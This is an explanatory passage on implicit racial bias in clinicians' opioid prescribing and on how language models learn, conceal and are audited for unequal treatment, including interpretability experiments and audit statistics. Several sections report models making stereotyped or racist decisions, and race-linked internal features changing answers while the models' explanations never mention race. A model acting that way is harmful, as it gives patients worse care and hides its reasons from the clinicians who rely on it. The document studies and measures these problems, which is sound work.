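Justman argues that these results are far too weak for a theory that describes unconscious bias as automatic and pervasive. Of the four positive studies in Maina's count, he accepts only Green's 2007 study, which he calls both the first success and the last. He rejects a dissertation because it found that IAT scores were related to treatment whatever the patient's race, so they did not predict a racial difference in treatment. He rejects another study because it measured how well counsellors expected to get on with Black and White patients rather than how they treated them. He also rejects the paediatric re-analysis because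 it was negative for three of its four conditions.

He also notes that two of the IAT's three founders helped run studies with null results, Greenwald the one on paediatricians and Brian Nosek the one using the knee-replacement case. In his view, they responded by looking for exceptions instead of doubting the theory. But they were willing to publish those results, which should count in their favour and is one reason to trust the record.

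Justman's other main example is a study by Musey and Kline (2017) of patients with chest pain in emergency departments. Doctors underestimated the risk of a serious heart problem in Black patients, but treatment and outcomes did not differ significantly by race. Musey and Kline had expected unconscious bias to produce unequal care, and suggested that the doctors might have consciously tried to avoid it or feared being sued over a missed heart attack.

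This shows that a racial difference in judgement does not always change treatment. It is weak evidence about whether doctors with stronger implicit bias treat patients differently, because Justman's account describes no IAT. Musey and Kline assumed the bias instead of measuring it. The result also fits the threshold account of prescribing, in which a small error in judgement changes treatment only for borderline patients.

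Justman is right that the evidence is thin, but his claim that only one study has succeeded was already out of date. Fiscella's experiment appeared in 2021, and Justman's article does not discuss it. Kalbaugh's study appeared in February 2025, after the journal had accepted Justman's article. Both reported positive results after 2007, though neither is strong enough to establish the theory.

The newer results also give some support to his complaint that the theory can accommodate any outcome. Green's team linked bias to less treatment for Black patients, and Kalbaugh's linked it to more. Both patterns are worse care, and guidelines on claudication existed independently of the study, so this is not simply a case of relabelling any difference as worse care. But the theory is difficult to test if it doesn't predict whether doctors will do too much or too little.

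Defenders of the theory can reply that the IAT is too unreliable to detect a real effect. At a reliability of 0.50, the measured slope would be about half the true slope.

The same reasoning makes the largest positive result harder to believe. If the pain IAT were that unreliable, the true interaction in Fiscella's experiment would be an odds ratio of about 0.01, so the racial gap in the odds would change almost eightyfold with each point on the IAT. It is more likely that chance inflated the estimate.

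A better objection to the null results is that the samples were small. Even Oliver's study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.27 between the correlations for Black and White patients on the cooperation test, and about 0.66 on the prejudice test, which had 72 doctors. These studies can rule out the large, automatic effect that Justman disputes, at least for the decisions they tested, but not a small effect that would still matter across millions of prescriptions.

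Gonzalez and colleagues offer another reply, that written cases give doctors the time and attention that Devine says people need to set a stereotype aside. The studies fit this idea moderately well. Two of the three studies that used real visits or procedures found an interaction, while only one of the studies with written cases clearly did. But Blair's study of real prescribing for blood pressure did not find one, and Gonzalez's own simulation found no significant effect even though it added the stresses of a clinic.

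Blood pressure treatment may be an exception because guidelines tell doctors when to increase it. If so, implicit bias would matter mainly when the right decision is unclear. That would explain the results of Green and Blair, but several other studies count against it. For example, the paediatric cases were deliberately ambiguous, yet the original analysis found no link between implicit bias and prescribing.

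In *The interaction of patient race, provider bias, and clinical ambiguity*, Hirsh et al. asked doctors in training to make decisions about Black and White patients in pain. The researchers expected racial differences in opioid decisions to be larger in ambiguous cases and among doctors with more implicit bias. Ambiguity helped explain differences in care. Doctors also varied in how much race and ambiguity affected their decisions, but neither their implicit nor explicit bias accounted for that variation.

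Fiscella's cancer patients also pose a difficulty for this reply, because their need for pain relief was clear. Doctors might instead have doubted the patients' honesty, since the actors played new patients from another state who had exceeded their prescribed dose, which could suggest opioid misuse as well as uncontrolled pain. If suspicion caused the interaction, the interaction should shrink when the same patient has a long history with the practice and has taken the drug as directed. Researchers could test this by varying those details alongside race, preferably with enough doctors to narrow the estimate and with each doctor seeing both Black and White patients.

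## How a language model could learn unequal prescribing

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts the next word well across a very large amount of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive output. If "oxycodone" follows a description of severe pain more often in the pretraining text when the patient is White, a model that predicts the text well will have learned that difference, even if no one at either stage told it that Black and White patients should get different drugs.

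A model that has learned a prescribing disparity exactly can reproduce, exaggerate or hide it, depending on how the model picks its words. Suppose that, in otherwise identical cases, doctors prescribed an opioid to 55% of White patients and 45% of Black patients, and a model learned these rates. If it chose its answers at random in proportion to the rates, it would reproduce the 10-point gap. If it always gave the likelier answer, it would recommend an opioid for every White patient and no Black patient. If the rates were instead 40% and 32%, like those in Thompson and colleagues' emergency-department data, a model that always gave the likelier answer would recommend an opioid for nobody, which would hide the gap.

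### Stereotypes and outdated medicine in ordinary text

Pretraining text includes false beliefs like those that Hoffman and colleagues found among medical trainees. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, describe a study by Omiye and colleagues, who asked four commercial models nine questions about such misconceptions, five times each. Every model's answers included some debunked race-based medicine, and they varied between repetitions. The models date from 2023, and answering a factual question wrongly is not the same as treating a patient wrongly, but the models had clearly learned such beliefs and kept them through fine-tuning.

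Models also exaggerate real differences between groups. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct to write case descriptions for several diseases and compared the patients it invented with US studies of real ones:

| Disease | Group | Share of the model's cases | Share of real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
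| Multiple sclerosis | Women | 94% | 76% |
| Sarcoidosis | Women | 98% | 64% |
| Sarcoidosis | Black patients | 69% | 38% |
| Hepatitis B | Asian patients | 74% | 21% |

This could come from favouring the likelier answer, as in the example above, or from textbooks that illustrate each disease with a typical patient.

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of training text's influence. The researchers trained nine small models from scratch, one for each combination of three designs and three collections of text. One collection was medical, mostly research articles and abstracts, and the other two came largely from the web. The researchers then measured how each model's likelihood of naming various painkillers changed when a case stated the patient's race instead of leaving it out.

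Models trained on medical text tended to prescribe more for Black patients, while those trained on general text tended to prescribe less, particularly non-opioids. The choice of text therefore probably matters, although designs trained on the same text also differed from one another. In this experiment, training on medical text did not reproduce the emergency-department gap and, if anything, shifted prescribing in the opposite direction.

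Even the lower prescribing by the web-trained models may not be a racial gap, because they also tended to prescribe fewer opioids when the case said the patient was White. The score is the number of drugs that showed a significant difference, so it doesn't measure how large the differences were. With only one model per combination, some of the variation could be chance. The models had at most 179 million parameters, while models in real use typically have billions.

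### Doubting language in clinical notes

Clinical notes sometimes describe patients as difficult, which research articles rarely do. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) cite several studies that found more signs of mistrust, negative descriptions and other stigmatising language in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. They also analysed more than four million nursing notes from one hospital in Boston and one in New York. In Boston, the word "difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients.

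These gaps are small, and some of the uses are harmless. For example, nurses used "difficult stick", which means a patient whose veins are hard to get a needle into, for 2.4% of Black patients and 1.1% of White patients. But "very difficult" was also more common for Black patients (4.9% compared with 3.9%).

A model can infer a patient's race from clinical notes without relying on insulting language or explicit mentions of race. Adam and colleagues deleted every explicit mention of race from the notes and trained models to predict it. Given one Black and one White patient chosen at random, the best model correctly identified which was which 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York. The clues included illnesses more common in one group, such as sickle cell disease, and words such as "kosher". References to redness and bruising pointed to White patients, which may mean that nurses were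 missing these signs on darker skin. After the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the Boston figure was still 73%.

Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the edited notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and usually said they were guessing. The researchers conclude that human supervisors could not tell if a model was relying on race. The physicians' uncertainty is better evidence for this than their accuracy, because the researchers had picked four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about. The model would have done no better than the physicians on those ten.

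Notes can also affect a model after training, when a clinician pastes one into a prompt. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency triage in which stigmatising language shifted models towards less aggressive management, and more of it had a larger effect. A model with no racial bias of its own would then still give worse recommendations for Black patients if their notes contained more of this language.

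### When the unequal prescription is the "right answer"

Developers may train a model to reproduce doctors' decisions, in which case an unequal prescription counts as correct. Adam and colleagues simulated this using real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults. They randomly assigned half the patients a condition that called for treatment, such as acute pain, then invented treatment records that favoured White patients. In one version, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients got the treatment.

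A model trained on these records recommended treatment less often for Black patients, although the notes never stated anyone's race. A 10-point gap in the records produced a 3-point gap in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly 10. The model reproduced only about a third of the bias, probably because it could not infer race perfectly. This model was a logistic regression on word counts, far simpler than a language model, and a model given the patient's race in the prompt might reproduce more of the bias.

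The clearest real case involves software that predicted health care costs, not a language model. US health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. This happened because the software used cost as a stand-in for need, and unequal access to care meant that health systems spent less on Black patients than on White ones. The difference averaged $1,801 a year, according to Healthcare Dive, and the study covered nearly 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital.

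Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that patients scoring in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme, and that doctors could recommend those from the 55th percentile up. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Correcting the bias would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. By industry estimates, health systems apply similar tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

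The software could predict costs accurately and still be wrong about need, so checking its predictions against the records would not have exposed the problem. A developer who fine-tuned a language model on past prescriptions would make the same substitution, treating an opioid prescription as though it meant the patient needed an opioid. Obermeyer's team could identify the cause because they had unusually good data on an algorithm already in use. Developers of commercial language models rarely disclose enough about how the models were trained for outsiders to do the same.

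### Fine-tuning and human ratings

Fine-tuning can hide a pattern that a model learned in pretraining. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 standard tests of bias and found almost no bias. For instance, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, the model correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. However, all eight models in their main study had already been trained on human ratings, so the study cannot show what that training removed.

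Young and Matthews suggest that an explicit label such as "Black patient" may trigger a guarded answer that a name alone would not. They cite research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect when race was not mentioned. Their own audit of newer models found no racial difference in pain treatment that was consistent across the models tested. But newer models differ from older ones in size and pretraining text as well as fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the result.

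Human ratings could also add bias. Raters often compare two answers and pick the better one, and Bai and colleagues speculate that this amplifies bias when a model compares two people. Their evidence is that GPT-4 was more biased when it compared people than when it assessed them one at a time. A proper test would compare the same model before and after training on the ratings.

### A word-association test for models

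Bai and colleagues adapted the IAT into a test that needs only a written prompt. The prompt offers two names or group labels, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half of them about weddings and half about offices. The model has to write one of the two names after each word. The score is:

bias = (share of wedding words given to Julia) + (share of office words given to Ben) − 1

If Julia gets all seven wedding words and Ben all seven office words, the score is 1, the maximum. If Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben six of the seven office words, it is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. An even split gives zero. (The formula printed in the article divides by the number of words each name received, which would turn 0.29 into 0.35, but the article's worked example uses the version above.)

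Across the eight models, the researchers found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes, and bias was strongest overall for race. GPT-4 had passed the explicit tests, but in one example it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", a score of 1.

That score is less extreme than it looks. The prompt forces a choice, so a model that leaned only slightly towards "black" for each unpleasant word would also score 1 if it always wrote the more likely answer. Each pair also becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one, so an early pattern can perpetuate itself. And "black" has gloomy meanings in English unrelated to people. Bias was smaller when the test used African or Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names, which suggests that the choice of words explains some of the result.

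To see whether the associations mattered, Bai and colleagues had models make related decisions. In one, GPT-4 wrote profiles of Julia and Ben and then decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. Each extra point on the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. Starting from even odds, that would raise the probability from 50% to about 73%. (The article calls this an increase in the "chance", but 2.68 is an odds ratio.)

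This link is stronger than most studies of clinicians have found, but the test made it easier to find. The decisions closely matched the word lists, and GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so its word pairs could have influenced its decisions.

The decisions also differed from prescribing, because a doctor usually decides whether one patient should get a drug, not which of two patients should. GPT-4 was less biased when it assessed people one at a time, though some bias remained. For example, it usually said that female students should study science, but slightly less often than it said they should study the humanities. The test may be more relevant when patients compete for something scarce, such as an intensive care bed.

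### What "implicit" can mean for a model

Bai and colleagues call a model's bias implicit only because they measured it indirectly, much as Greenwald and colleagues do with the IAT. They say the term implies nothing about whether the model is conscious of the bias. They also warn against comparing their scores with human IAT scores, since their test involves no reaction times.

A fine-tuned model partly resembles a clinician. Like the adults in Devine's account, it has old associations from its culture and newer training that contradicts them. Writing out its reasoning before answering may help it override the old associations, as extra time helps people. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated Bai's word test with and without this reasoning and found that the reasoning reduced bias selectively.

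The analogy with human implicit bias fails on awareness. *Could you be wrong* (2025) points out that the bias in Bai's test counts as implicit partly because the prompt asks only for word pairs. When the researchers prompted ChatGPT to say more, it immediately identified the bias in its associations. Yet when Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its answers, it mostly failed to find any. Whether a model identifies its bias seems to depend on the prompt, so its answer is a poor basis for calling the bias unconscious.

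Clinicians' biases vary, and some clinicians favour Black patients, so these biases partly cancel out. But one model may advise thousands of clinicians, and any bias it has would push in the same direction each time.

A more useful meaning of "implicit" for a model would be that the patient's identity changes the model's answer but does not appear in its stated reasons. Researchers can test for that without having to decide whether a model is aware of anything.

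### Patient identity inside the model

The best way to test it is to change how the model represents the patient's identity. Anyone can inspect an open model's internal activity, and researchers can alter it while the model is answering. Ahsan and colleagues did this with OLMo, which processes text through a series of layers. They recorded the activity that the sentence "The patient is Male" produced in one middle layer, amplified it, and inserted it while the model was writing about patients with multiple sclerosis. The model then described every patient as male, and little else in its text changed.

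Race was harder to alter than gender. It depended on early and middle layers together, and changing a single layer had less effect.

The researchers then used 1,000 hospital summaries to ask OLMo whether patients with anxiety were at risk of depression, changing the patient's gender or race only by altering the model's internal activity. The answer was yes more often for women than for men, by 3.5 percentage points, and more often for Black than White patients, by 8.3 points, though the racial gap varied a lot with the wording of the question. Research cited by the team found that doctors diagnose depression more often in women and Black adults, so the model may be applying group averages to individuals, a form of statistical discrimination.

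Real clinical notes often hint at identity without stating it, for example by mentioning an interpreter. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found that three open models responded to such hints through many internal units. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing the activity of units linked to the wrong label corrected about 80% of the Llama errors tested. But the prompt offered only three races, so suppressing "Asian" was bound to make "White" more likely. The team did not test whether the same units affect treatment advice.

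Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, come closest to showing a hidden influence of race on clinical judgement. They applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, to two versions of Google's Gemma 2. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American" and to conditions more common in Black patients, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

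When the researchers turned this feature up, the share of patients whom the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up features for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason, so a clinician reading them would not have seen what had changed the answer.

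The size of the effect is less informative, because Ahsan and Wallace chose how far to turn the feature up partly by how often doing so produced a "yes". The feature also responds to violence and drug use, so turning it up may have added those ideas directly rather than through the patient's race.

Their results on pain treatment were much less dramatic. They used Q-Pain, a public set of 55 pain cases that other researchers wrote in 2021 to test models for racial and gender bias, and changed only the stated race. The odds of recommending pain medication were about 1.2 times as high for Black patients as for White patients in the smaller model, and about 0.8 times as high in the larger one. These opposite results from two models in the same family are hard to reconcile with the idea that both simply inherited the human disparity.

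Switching off the race features barely changed these answers. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases, race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about credit decisions, where altering a model's internal activity showed that race mattered but a sparse autoencoder found no feature for it. Telling the Gemma models not to make assumptions based on race worked better. This narrowed the racial gap in four of five clinical tasks, including pain treatment in both models, but overcorrected in the fifth, on cocaine abuse.

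## How to test a model for unequal treatment

A counterfactual audit is a vignette experiment with a language model in place of the clinician. The auditor gives the model the same case several times, changing only the patient's identity, and compares the answers.

Unequal treatment is easier to test for in a model than in a doctor. A doctor who reads the same case twice will notice, so researchers often show each doctor one version and compare answers across doctors. A model that keeps no memory between sessions can answer every version. Most models choose their words partly at random, so an answer may change even when the patient's details don't. The auditor can check for this by running the identical prompt again.

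### Flips, noise and direction

Suppose the model answers yes or no to prescribing an opioid, and the auditor scores yes as 1 and no as 0. Four measures are useful:

- The **flip rate** is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the identity changes.
- The **noise floor** is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the auditor runs the identical prompt again.
- The **mean paired difference** is the score for one identity minus the score for the other on the same case, averaged over all cases. Unlike the flip rate, it has a direction.
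- The **minimum detectable difference** is the smallest true difference that the audit would have a good chance of detecting, usually 80%.

A hypothetical audit tests whether a model recommends an opioid in 1,000 cases, each with a Black and a White version. The answer differs between versions in 100 cases, a flip rate of 10%. But when the auditor reruns identical prompts, the answer changes in 90 cases, a noise floor of 9%. Of the 100 flips, 50 favour the White patient and 50 favour the Black patient, so the mean paired difference is zero and the audit provides no evidence of bias. If 80 of the flips had favoured the White patient and 20 the Black patient, the flip rate would still be 10%, but the model would have recommended an opioid for White patients 6 percentage points more often.

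A flip rate is hard to interpret on its own. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added short demographic descriptions to medical exam questions, and 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. Some of those changes may be noise. Others may come from adding any words at all, because the original prompt did not mention identity.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show mathematically why even a comparison with the noise floor can mislead. Suppose that, for one case, a model prescribes an opioid to the White patient with probability 0.6 and to the Black patient with probability 0.5. The answers differ when one patient gets the drug and the other does not:

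flip rate = (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.50

Rerunning the White version changes the answer with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and rerunning the Black version does so with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. The average is 0.49, so a gap of 10 percentage points in prescribing has raised the flip rate by only one point. In general:

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

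Squaring the difference between two probabilities makes small gaps almost disappear. Testers also need to measure the noise floor for both identities. If the probabilities were 0.6 for the White patient and 0.8 for the Black patient, the flip rate would be 0.44, below the White patient's noise floor of 0.48 despite the 20-point gap.

In the imaginary audit, the extra point of flips could therefore hide a 10-point shift in every case. But the flips went equally in both directions, which is evidence against a consistent shift. Auditors can check this with McNemar's test, which ignores the cases where the answer stayed the same and tests whether the flips went one way more often than chance would explain. In simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a 10-point shift in every case produced a significant result in 15% of audits with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. When half the cases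 shifted each way, the test rarely detected anything, even with 300 cases. To find effects that cancel out like this, auditors need to rerun each version of each case many times.

### How often models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much a model's decisions vary by chance. They gave the same 16 invented cases ten times each to a model that their software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. Any two runs of the same case differed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care, 2.5% for prescribing any opioid and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so the model may have interpreted that question differently each time. The opioid rate may be low partly because some of the patients had little pain, which made the decision easy.

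Across six models, the overall noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Model size did not predict it, since the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest figures. An auditor therefore can't use one model's noise floor to test another. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) excluded one small medical model from its bias tests because the model's predictions were fully consistent across reruns only 3.7% of the time.

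Auditors can reduce the noise by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely word each time. This removed all inconsistency in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model on a commercial server still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time. However, a model that always gives the most likely answer can exaggerate a small gap between groups, so the audit should use the settings that patients or clinicians will encounter.

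A pilot by the same team shows how easily random variation can be mistaken for bias. Changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid altered 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original prompt unchanged altered 5 of 24. The pilot had only four cases, and the researchers drew no conclusion about bias from it.

### How small a gap an audit can detect

The minimum detectable difference depends on how much the paired differences vary from case to case (their standard deviation, *s*) and on the number of cases (*n*):

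minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × standard error = 2.80 × *s* / √*n*

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. With 50 cases and a standard deviation of 0.2, the detectable difference is 2.80 × 0.2 / √50, or about 0.08. For a yes-or-no decision, that is 8 percentage points, which equals the gap between White and Black patients in Thompson and colleagues' emergency-department data. An audit of this size would probably detect a gap that large but could easily miss one half as big. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many cases.

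An audit's sample size is the number of cases it uses, however many times the model answers each one. In one part of their audit, Young and Matthews collected 30 pairs of answers for each identity, but the pairs came from only six cases. Rerunning a case makes its average more precise but doesn't show how the model would treat a different patient. Even if all six cases had shown a difference in the same direction, the lowest possible p value would have been 2/64, or 0.031, which is too high to remain significant after correcting for the seven identities they compared with a White man.

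To show that a model treats patients equally, an auditor has to choose the largest acceptable difference and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. A statistically non-significant result does not establish this. Young and Matthews chose margins of one point on a 10-point pain scale and 10 percentage points for opioid decisions. The opioid margin is wider than the emergency-department gap, so a model could pass while reproducing a disparity of that size. They also report results for a stricter margin of 5 percentage points.

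### Stated race, names and dialect

An auditor can state a patient's race or imply it through a name or writing style. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these cues lead to the same conclusion about bias. The researchers sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking whether a symptom needed a doctor, what salary to request, and whether an employer or other party had broken the law. They cued race with an explicit statement, a first name, an earlier conversation by a real Black or White user, or a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English.

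In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. An auditor who used only one cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, and with more than 100,000 prompts for most cues, even a trivial difference can be statistically clear. Even so, the cue affected the answers more than the group did. Changes in the models' answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same type of cue, but at only 0.66 between different cues for the same race.

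Models often don't infer a user's race from a name. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. If an audit that uses names finds no unequal treatment, the reason may be only that the model did not connect the names with a race.

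Cues also carry information besides the trait they are meant to signal. One of the models, OLMo 2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other models. It was probably responding to the wording. Tonneau and colleagues also compared dialect only with standard English, not with a White dialect, so the results combine the effects of race with those of informality and grammar. The results still matter to patients, who would get different advice whatever the reason, but they are weak evidence that the models were responding to race.

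The best way to indicate a patient's identity in a test depends on how the model will receive that information in practice. A hospital record may state a patient's race, while a patient typing at home may reveal it only through their name or the way they write. An audit of one situation provides little evidence about the other.

If an audit uses only one name for each group, the auditor cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name. The two Black actresses in the chest-pain experiment posed a similar problem. Young and Matthews used two names per group and found that the model Gemma 3 rated White male patients' pain slightly lower than almost every other patient's. Most of this difference came from the name Greg Baker. The other identities averaged 0.13 points more than Greg Baker but only 0.01 more than Todd Walsh, the other White man. If Greg Baker had been the only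 White man, the audit would have seemed to show a small bias in favour of everyone else. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it could be due to chance.

### Random seeds and many comparisons

A random seed is a number that fixes a model's random choices. If the auditor uses the same seed for both versions of a case, the two answers share some of the same randomness, which can make the difference between them less noisy. But in Young and Matthews' audit, half of the 22 model configurations that accepted a seed showed no benefit, including all those that wrote out lengthy reasoning before answering. A small difference early in the reasoning can probably change everything after it.

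Shared seeds can also make a comparison with the noise floor unfair, because reruns have to use different seeds. One model, Ministral 3, changed its opioid decision in 17.1% of identical reruns but only 7.6% of identity swaps, which made it look more consistent when the patient changed. When Young and Matthews used different seeds for the identity swaps too, the rate for swaps rose to 18.8%.

Auditors also need to correct for the number of comparisons. An audit of eight identities involves seven comparisons with the reference patient, and auditors may repeat these for several models, cues and outcomes. The Holm correction limits the chance of any false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, usually to 5%.

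Seven comparisons with the same White man all depend on the model's answers for him, so one unusual answer shifts all seven together. Even after correction, seven differences in the same direction are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear.

### Rating patients or ranking them

Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more biased when it compared people, which suggests that the format of the question could affect an audit's results. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side.

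In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, with names as the only sign of race and gender. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked it against three others. Three areas, three formats and four group comparisons gave 36 planned contrasts. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the reversal did not appear.

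This null result is more informative for ratings than for rankings, which were much less precise. In triage, ratings of Black and White patients differed by 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.015 to 0.021. But the smallest difference in triage rankings that Vohra and Ravikiran could reliably detect was 0.232 places, more than three times the largest ranking penalty in the charity benchmark, 0.067 places. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the charity one, but only after collecting more data.

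They also checked their method by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings, which few auditors do. They estimated an artificial disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but could not distinguish the second estimate from zero.

The paper's title overstates its results, since neither the format nor the wording of the instructions detectably changed how the models treated each group. The main effect of the audit's design came from list position. Models ranked the first candidate on the list 0.11 places higher, about twice the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically clear. Auditors can control for position by placing each group in every position equally often.

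An audit is counterfactual only if every identity appears with the same cases. In the study's test of different wording, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. Vohra and Ravikiran then found that their schedule had mistakenly paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording was −0.01.

Even a small difference in scores can change a ranking. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) found that small changes in job applicants' scores moved them several places on a shortlist.

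The choice of test also matters when comparing models. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten leading models. Most of the tests detected bias, but they generally disagreed on which models were the most biased.

### Questions that are too easy

A test case can reveal unequal treatment only if it requires the model to make a judgment. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating and asked four models to assess the pain. Two models copied the rating every time, and the other two copied it in 61% and 83% of answers. A copied rating is the same for every patient, so the researchers removed the rating from the cases and described the patient's behaviour instead.

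Q-Pain's yes-or-no question about whether to prescribe now has the same problem. Roy and colleagues gave its ten postoperative cases to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1, each with eight combinations of race and sex. GPT-3's probability of refusing treatment in these cases had been about 26%. The newer models almost always prescribed, and the probability of refusal was at most 0.65% for the three models with a reported figure. A model that prescribes to everyone shows no gap, but it might still treat patients unequally in harder cases. Similarly, a biased doctor might treat all patients with severe pain alike.

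Roy and colleagues therefore developed an extended test, Q-PAIN++. The original question offers a low dose (one week's supply) or a high dose (four weeks). They added a middle dose (two weeks) and "none of the above", but kept the patient details the same. They also tested each model with guidelines. A search tool found ten relevant passages in a collection of 77 guidelines on pain and surgical care and added them to the prompt. The table shows how often the models chose the same dose as Q-Pain's clinical expert.

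| Model | Two doses | Middle dose and "none" added | Two doses, with guidelines | Middle dose and "none" added, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 68% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 59% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15% | 0% | 88% | 63% |

The extra options reduced accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points without guidelines and 14 points with them. With guidelines, the extra options made GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 much less accurate but the other two models slightly more accurate.

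Accuracy here means agreement with an expert who chose the low dose in all ten cases, so a model that always picked the smallest supply would score 100%. Guidelines that urge caution with opioids could raise the score simply by pushing every answer towards the low dose. The drop still shows that the list of options influenced the prescription. When Roy and colleagues redefined the middle dose as three weeks in a version of the test with more patient details, models chose it 7.2 percentage points less often on average. They were therefore responding partly to the length of the supply, not just picking the middle option.

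To look for demographic gaps, the researchers added 20 combinations of mental health history, previous opioid use and chronic pain, which gave 1,600 prompts for each set of options. Differences between groups were small in seven of the eight configurations (four models, with and without guidelines). The exception was Llama 3.1 without guidelines. Its doses differed significantly between groups, though the effect was small, and a quarter of its answers to the four-option version contained no usable dose. Adding guidelines removed the difference between groups.

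Calling the differences small needs some qualification, because in the GPT configurations the share of patients who got the low dose differed by up to 10 percentage points between the highest and lowest of the eight groups. That is as large as some human disparities, but the highest and lowest of eight groups will usually differ somewhat by chance. The 1,600 prompts also come from only ten original cases, and the researchers ran each prompt once, so they have no measure of how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

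The order of the guideline passages affected one model's decisions. When Roy and colleagues reversed the order, GPT-5.4 matched the expert's decision to prescribe in 69 of 80 answers, compared with 79 when the order was random. The other three models matched it in at least 78 of 80 answers either way. The test was not rerun, so some of GPT-5.4's changes could be noise. But a clinician would not expect the order of the evidence to matter, and an audit that varied only the patient's identity would have missed the problem.

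### When a different answer is right

A model is sometimes right to change its answer when the patient's demographic details change. For example, an epilepsy drug that can harm a foetus may suit a man but not a woman who could become pregnant, and a model that ignored this difference would be dangerous. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that researchers often define fairness as treating everyone identically partly because this is easy to measure, although groups sometimes differ in ways that matter. Treating groups differently is still discrimination when the differences between them are not relevant to the decision.

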